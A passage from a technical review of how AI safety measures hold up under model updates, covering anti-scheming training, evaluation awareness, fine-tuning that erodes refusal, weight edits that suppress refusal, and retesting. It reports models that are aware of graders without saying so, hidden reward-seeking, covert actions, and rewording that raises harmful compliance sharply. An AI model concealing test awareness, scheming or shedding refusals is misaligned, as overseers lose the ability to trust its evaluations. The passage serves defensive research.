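The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the study does not establish whether safety training would reduce reward-seeking. Measuring the gap before and after anti-scheming training would help answer that. The evidence for growth during RL comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. So a small gap in a new model could mean either that it is not reward-seeking or that it did not adopt the beliefs.

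Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These findings matter for the anti-scheming results because they show that a model can be aware of grading without writing about it.

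### Telling a changed disposition from a hidden one

Four kinds of observation could help to separate the two:

| Observation | If the disposition has changed | If it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the safeguard | Good behaviour continues | The old behaviour returns |
| Vary the cues | Error rates stay similar | Error rates jump under some cues |
| Read or alter internal states | Suppressing awareness of a test changes little | Suppressing it brings misbehaviour back |
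| Retrain on a little bad data | The model relearns the behaviour slowly | The behaviour returns after a few examples |

A developer can easily remove a runtime safeguard, but with a trained model can remove only outside supports, such as a monitor, a safety prompt or the model's belief that a grader is present. The contrastive documents remove that belief.

Cues are useful only if they resemble the differences between testing and real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore separates awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. If real users assign the same suspicious-looking task, the model will probably suspect a test then too, so the result is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use. An unrealistic file system or a fake company is a bigger problem, because real users' systems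 will not contain it. The institute collected records of real deployments to compare testing with real use.

Internal states can help researchers decide which cues to try. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against several kinds of bad advice. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared the hidden state each one produced, just before the answer, with the average state during inoculated training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the amount of misalignment a prompt caused was 0.89 for the 7B models and 0.77 for the 14B models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. This correlation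 does not prove that the similar state causes the misbehaviour, and a developer needs to know the training context to compute the similarity.

Researchers can test what causes a behaviour by altering the model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes earlier work in which steering made a model act less as if it were in a test. A runtime method can therefore help researchers check what training has done, even if the operator never uses it as a safeguard. But steering has side effects. If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress awareness of a test, the steering vector may have weakened refusal directly, so they also need to apply it where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

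Retraining experiments also need a control. If a safety-trained model starts scheming after 50 bad examples, that is little evidence that the disposition survived safety training unless a similar model that never schemed needs many more. The small rise from 0.3% to 0.8% in the anti-scheming study is encouraging, but the added training was meant to improve capabilities rather than to restore covert actions. A stricter experiment would train the anti-scheming model and a comparison model on the same examples of covert action, then count how many each needs to reach the original 8.7% rate.

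## What survives when the model is updated

Developers rarely retrain a model just to test whether its safe behaviour lasts, but every update is an uncontrolled test of this. A safety measure built for the old version can stop working after an update without producing an error message.

What a team has to redo depends on the kind of update:

| Change | Text insertion | Activation steering | Safety training |
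|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same model | Keep the text | Rebuild the vector from the new activations | Repeat part of it if safety has fallen |
| Replacement by a new model | Check access to the trace, then the trigger and wording | Build a new vector, or fit a map from the old model | Train again, preferably on the new model's own responses |
| New safety policy | Rewrite the text and give any safety scorer the new rules | Collect new safe and unsafe examples and rebuild the vector | Generate new examples and train again |
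| New prompt format or reasoning style | Update the trigger strings | Check the token and layer where the software acts | Add examples in the new format if safety has fallen |

All twelve cases also need a new test. Text insertion requires the least rework, but it depends on details that a provider can change without notice. If the software waits for a particular marker and the new model opens its reasoning with a different one, the software never inserts anything. An update can also remove the access that insertion relies on, as when Anthropic's newer models stopped accepting prefilled replies.

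### How later training weakens safety

Further training can make a model less safe even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as forgetting, in which training on a new task disturbs weights that safe behaviour depends on. Reasoning training made R1-Onevision less safe, and also the three Qwen-based models that Huang and colleagues tested, though by very different amounts.

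Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, each on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Harmful responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. After fine-tuning, a probe of the hidden states could still identify harmful requests with about 98% accuracy, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models apparently still encoded whether a request was harmful, but this information affected their responses less reliably.

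The researchers measured how far training had moved the hidden state along a safety direction s, which points from compliance towards refusal:

d = (h_after − h_before) · s

Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and training moves a state from (4, 5) to (2, 5.5). The change is (−2, 0.5), so the displacement along s is d = −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, which means the state has moved away from refusal. In the 7B model, the average displacement in the layers most relevant to safety was −7.08. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward refusal and others away from it, and the average was near zero, yet the model lost almost as much safety. The explanation therefore fits the 7B model better.

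The proposed remedy adds a penalty proportional to d² to the training loss, so that the model can learn to reason without drifting along s. It restored safety in both models and preserved their scores on reasoning tests. The only safety training data it needs is a fixed set of contrasting responses for finding s.

A developer can't assume that this kind of damage will or won't occur. Zhu and colleagues did not find the same combination of lost safety and preserved reasoning in a 14B Qwen model, in Gemma or Ministral models similar in size to the 3B model, or in the 3B model itself after training on a different mathematics dataset. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that lose safety in another way, by using their new reasoning ability to argue themselves out of refusing.

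Safety can also rise and fall during a single model's development. Latif and colleagues tested published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open 7B model with an ordinary branch and a reasoning branch. These are the shares of harmful prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that led to unsafe answers:

| Stage | Ordinary branch | Reasoning branch |
|---|---|---|
| Before either branch | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 4.8% | 13.8% |
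| Final version, after DPO and RL | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The branches used different data and objectives, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But in both branches, the final version was less safe on this test than the version after SFT.

Training intended to improve behaviour can also make it worse. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B much less safe, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that behaviour suited to research tasks can carry over to privacy-sensitive ones, where it is inappropriate. But capability training after the anti-scheming work raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

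Developers can sometimes restore safety that a model loses in an update. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 10.5% for the original. Latif and colleagues reduced the rate to 9.9% with their low-memory training method, and accuracy in mathematics fell by only half a point. They did a single training run and did not adequately test whether the repaired model refused more harmless requests.

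### Steering written into the weights

An operator normally applies a steering vector while the model runs, but a developer can build some kinds of steering into the weights. Let W be a matrix that produces part of the hidden state, and d a direction of length 1. The edit is

W′ = W − a × d(dᵀW)

When a = 1, this part of the model can no longer add anything along d. If d = (1, 0) and the matrix would have produced (3, 4), the edited matrix produces (0, 4). A negative a strengthens the output along d.

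Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive ordinary training. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to suppress refusal or to make answers shorter. They then trained every weight in one of two ways. One was SFT on a general instruction dataset, of which roughly 0.1% was refusals. The other was RL with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The share of the edit's effect that survived is

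preservation = (refusal before edit − refusal after training) / (refusal before edit − refusal after edit)

For Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, this is (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%.

| Model | Refusals before edit | After edit | After edit and SFT | After edit and RL | Effect kept, SFT | Effect kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 38% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 47% | 100% |
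| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −4% | 89% |

On average, suppression of refusal kept 31% of its effect under SFT and 98% under RL. The edit for short answers kept 73% of its effect under SFT and all of it under RL. The researchers conclude that an edit fades more when the training data favour the opposite behaviour, since the SFT data contained refusals but few examples that favoured long answers. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of refusals, and SOLAR went back to long answers even though few examples favoured them. The SFT and RL runs also used different data, so the results don't establish that RL weakens edits less than SFT does.

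Training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even where the behaviour had returned completely. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. A developer therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights.

These edits mostly made the models less safe, so their failure was good for safety. Training data that reward compliance would instead work against an edit that strengthens refusal, but Glass and colleagues did not test that case. They also did not compare their edits with the same behaviour acquired through training alone, so the study doesn't show whether steering or safety training lasts longer. They recommend steering at runtime where possible, because an operator can recompute the vector after each update.

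### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector from the old model may not fit the new one, because their hidden states can differ in length. Even if the lengths match, the two models can represent the same information along different directions. For example, if refusal lies along (1, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one, steering the new model along (1, 0) does not affect refusal.

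McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Their internal coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. After such a rotation, an old vector would have almost no overlap with the direction it was meant to match. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any given direction, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions.

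A tool that describes one copy's hidden states as combinations of features failed on the other copies, where it did worse than predicting their average state. After McCann fitted a rotation between two copies on one batch of text, the tool recovered 85% to 99% of the variation. Steering vectors transferred without this rotation changed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the metric used, measures only the size of a change, so the result shows disruption without establishing that the intended behaviour was reversed.

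Coordinates also drifted within one training run, by about half as much as between separate runs. The within-run comparison covered nearly all of the model's initial training, so a short fine-tuning run should move the coordinates much less. Nobody has tested the rotation account on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

For models with hidden states of different lengths, researchers fit a more general map from old states to new ones:

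h_new ≈ M h_old + b

If the map Mh + b converts a state h in the old model to the matching state in the new one, adding a vector v to h changes the result by Mv, so Mv is the vector to add in the new model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this approach, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies a similar map to steer larger models with vectors from smaller ones in the same family. Transfer seems to work better between related models. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), directions that control refusal transferred well between Llama models but much less well from Llama to Qwen.

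For most operators, a map saves little work. Fitting one requires running both models on the same texts, and an operator who can do that can usually build a new vector directly. Self-Guard, for example, needed only 1,000 harmful prompts.

Building a new vector may still fail. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered factual accuracy and simple word tasks, not safety. One method computes a "function vector" from worked examples and adds it to the hidden state so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. With default settings, this method reached 90% of the accuracy the model achieves when given five examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of components raised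 that share to 52%. The best settings varied widely, so a team that rebuilds its vector but keeps the old layer and strength could easily conclude that steering does not work on the new model.

### A different training method on the same base model

Changing only the method of safety training can also affect steering. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: SFT, SFT with reasoning that justifies each decision, and ORPO. ORPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses, like DPO, but needs no frozen copy of the model. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak first and the ORR on XSTest second:

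| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three models. Adding reasoning to SFT changed the ASR by less than 6 points but greatly reduced over-refusal. Plain SFT raised the sum of the ASR and the over-refusal rate on every model.

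The methods also changed how the models compute refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

These differences affected steering. Steering Gemma towards refusal in the layers where the signal was strongest lowered the ASR by 18.8 points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 after plain SFT. Steering in the layers with the most causal influence on refusal had less effect in both cases. However Llama was trained, steering it at a strength of 10 cut its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 28–36% to 0–4%.

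A team that switches from SFT to ORPO should therefore search for the best layer and strength again, even if it keeps the same base model. The comparison is imperfect because ORPO needed paired responses, so its training data differed somewhat, and because 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

### When the policy changes

Operators may need to enforce a new rule before they have data to train on it, which favours runtime methods that read a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes safety scorers that receive the policy along with the text they judge, so an operator can revise the rules without retraining. A conventional classifier learns its rules from labelled examples and needs retraining when they change. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples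 could still be more accurate. Reasoning about policies also takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches.

*BabelSafe* (2026) offers some evidence of this flexibility. Its scorer, which also reads the rules at runtime, did about as well on rules added later as on rules from its initial training.

Putting the policy in the main model's prompt is just as quick, but the model may not follow it. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, compared this with training. In their method, a strong model reads the new policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model then trains on them by on-policy self-distillation, with corrections from a copy that has the policy. To select useful requests, the researchers calculate

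score = average log p(model's own response) − average log p(policy-guided response)

Both probabilities come from the model without the policy. Averages of −0.2 and −2.5 give a score of 2.3, which means the policy calls for a response the model would hardly ever write. Averages of −0.2 and −0.3 give 0.1, so there is little to learn. Training uses the requests with the highest scores.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model:

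| Method | ASR, average of four tests | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 31.5% | 5.6% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 14.8% | 44.9% |
| SFT on policy-based responses | 8.0% | 18.4% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 11.2% | 44.6% |

Training worked better than the prompt here, but the prompt worked better than light LoRA training in the earlier experiment, where Qwen3 models wrote their own guidelines. The studies differ in their models, policies and training, so neither ranking is general. It makes sense to put an urgent rule in the prompt or the scorer immediately and train it into the model later. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a small learned prefix that a vendor can send to customers before the next full release.

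### What to test again

A useful retest starts with the new model alone, then adds each safeguard separately, and finally tests them together. Otherwise, a safer new model can hide a broken safeguard. The team should measure ASR and ORR each time and repeat its tests of ordinary ability. It should also cover every reasoning mode users can select, because switching reasoning on made Qwen3 models less safe without any change to their weights.

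Latif and colleagues score the reasoning trace and the answer separately and also count missing answers. On AILuminate, 18.3% of VibeThinker-3B's answers were unsafe, but it answered only 63.8% of the prompts. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7% without making the model any safer.

Rewording the requests matters even more. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and with 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles. A team that reuses only its old prompts could miss a loss of safety this large. Developers who used a safety prompt during training also need to test without it, because people who download the model may leave it out.

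The test has to be large enough to detect the change. Suppose the true ASR rises from 5% to 8%. With 200 separate prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 200] = 2.5 percentage points

A 3-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 prompts for each version, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the rise is clear. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the standard error further.

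### One update from start to finish

A hypothetical team runs an 8B reasoning model with three safeguards: a sentence inserted at the start of the reasoning trace, a steering vector towards refusal, and ThinkSafe training with LoRA. The model's successor has hidden states of 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096 and opens its reasoning with a different marker. All the results below are invented.

| Version of the new model | ASR | ORR |
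|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30% | 3% |
| Old sentence, old trigger | 30% | 3% |
| Old sentence, new trigger | 20% | 4% |
| New safety training | 9% | 5% |
| New training and new vector | 7% | 6% |
| New training, new vector and sentence | 6% | 11% |

At first the sentence has no effect, and the team finds from the software's log that it was never inserted. Correcting the trigger takes a few minutes. The old LoRA weights do not fit the new model, so the team reuses its training prompts, generates new responses with the new model, filters them and trains again.

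The team builds the new steering vector only after this training, because training changes the hidden states. It chooses the layer and strength using prompts that are not in the final test. If the hidden states had stayed the same length, the old vector would have loaded without an error but might have done nothing useful, which is more dangerous than a failure that produces an error message.

Adding the sentence to the other two safeguards lowers ASR by 1 point but raises ORR by 5 points. The team leaves the sentence out, although it was worth having on the old model. They keep the corrected trigger in case a later update weakens the training.
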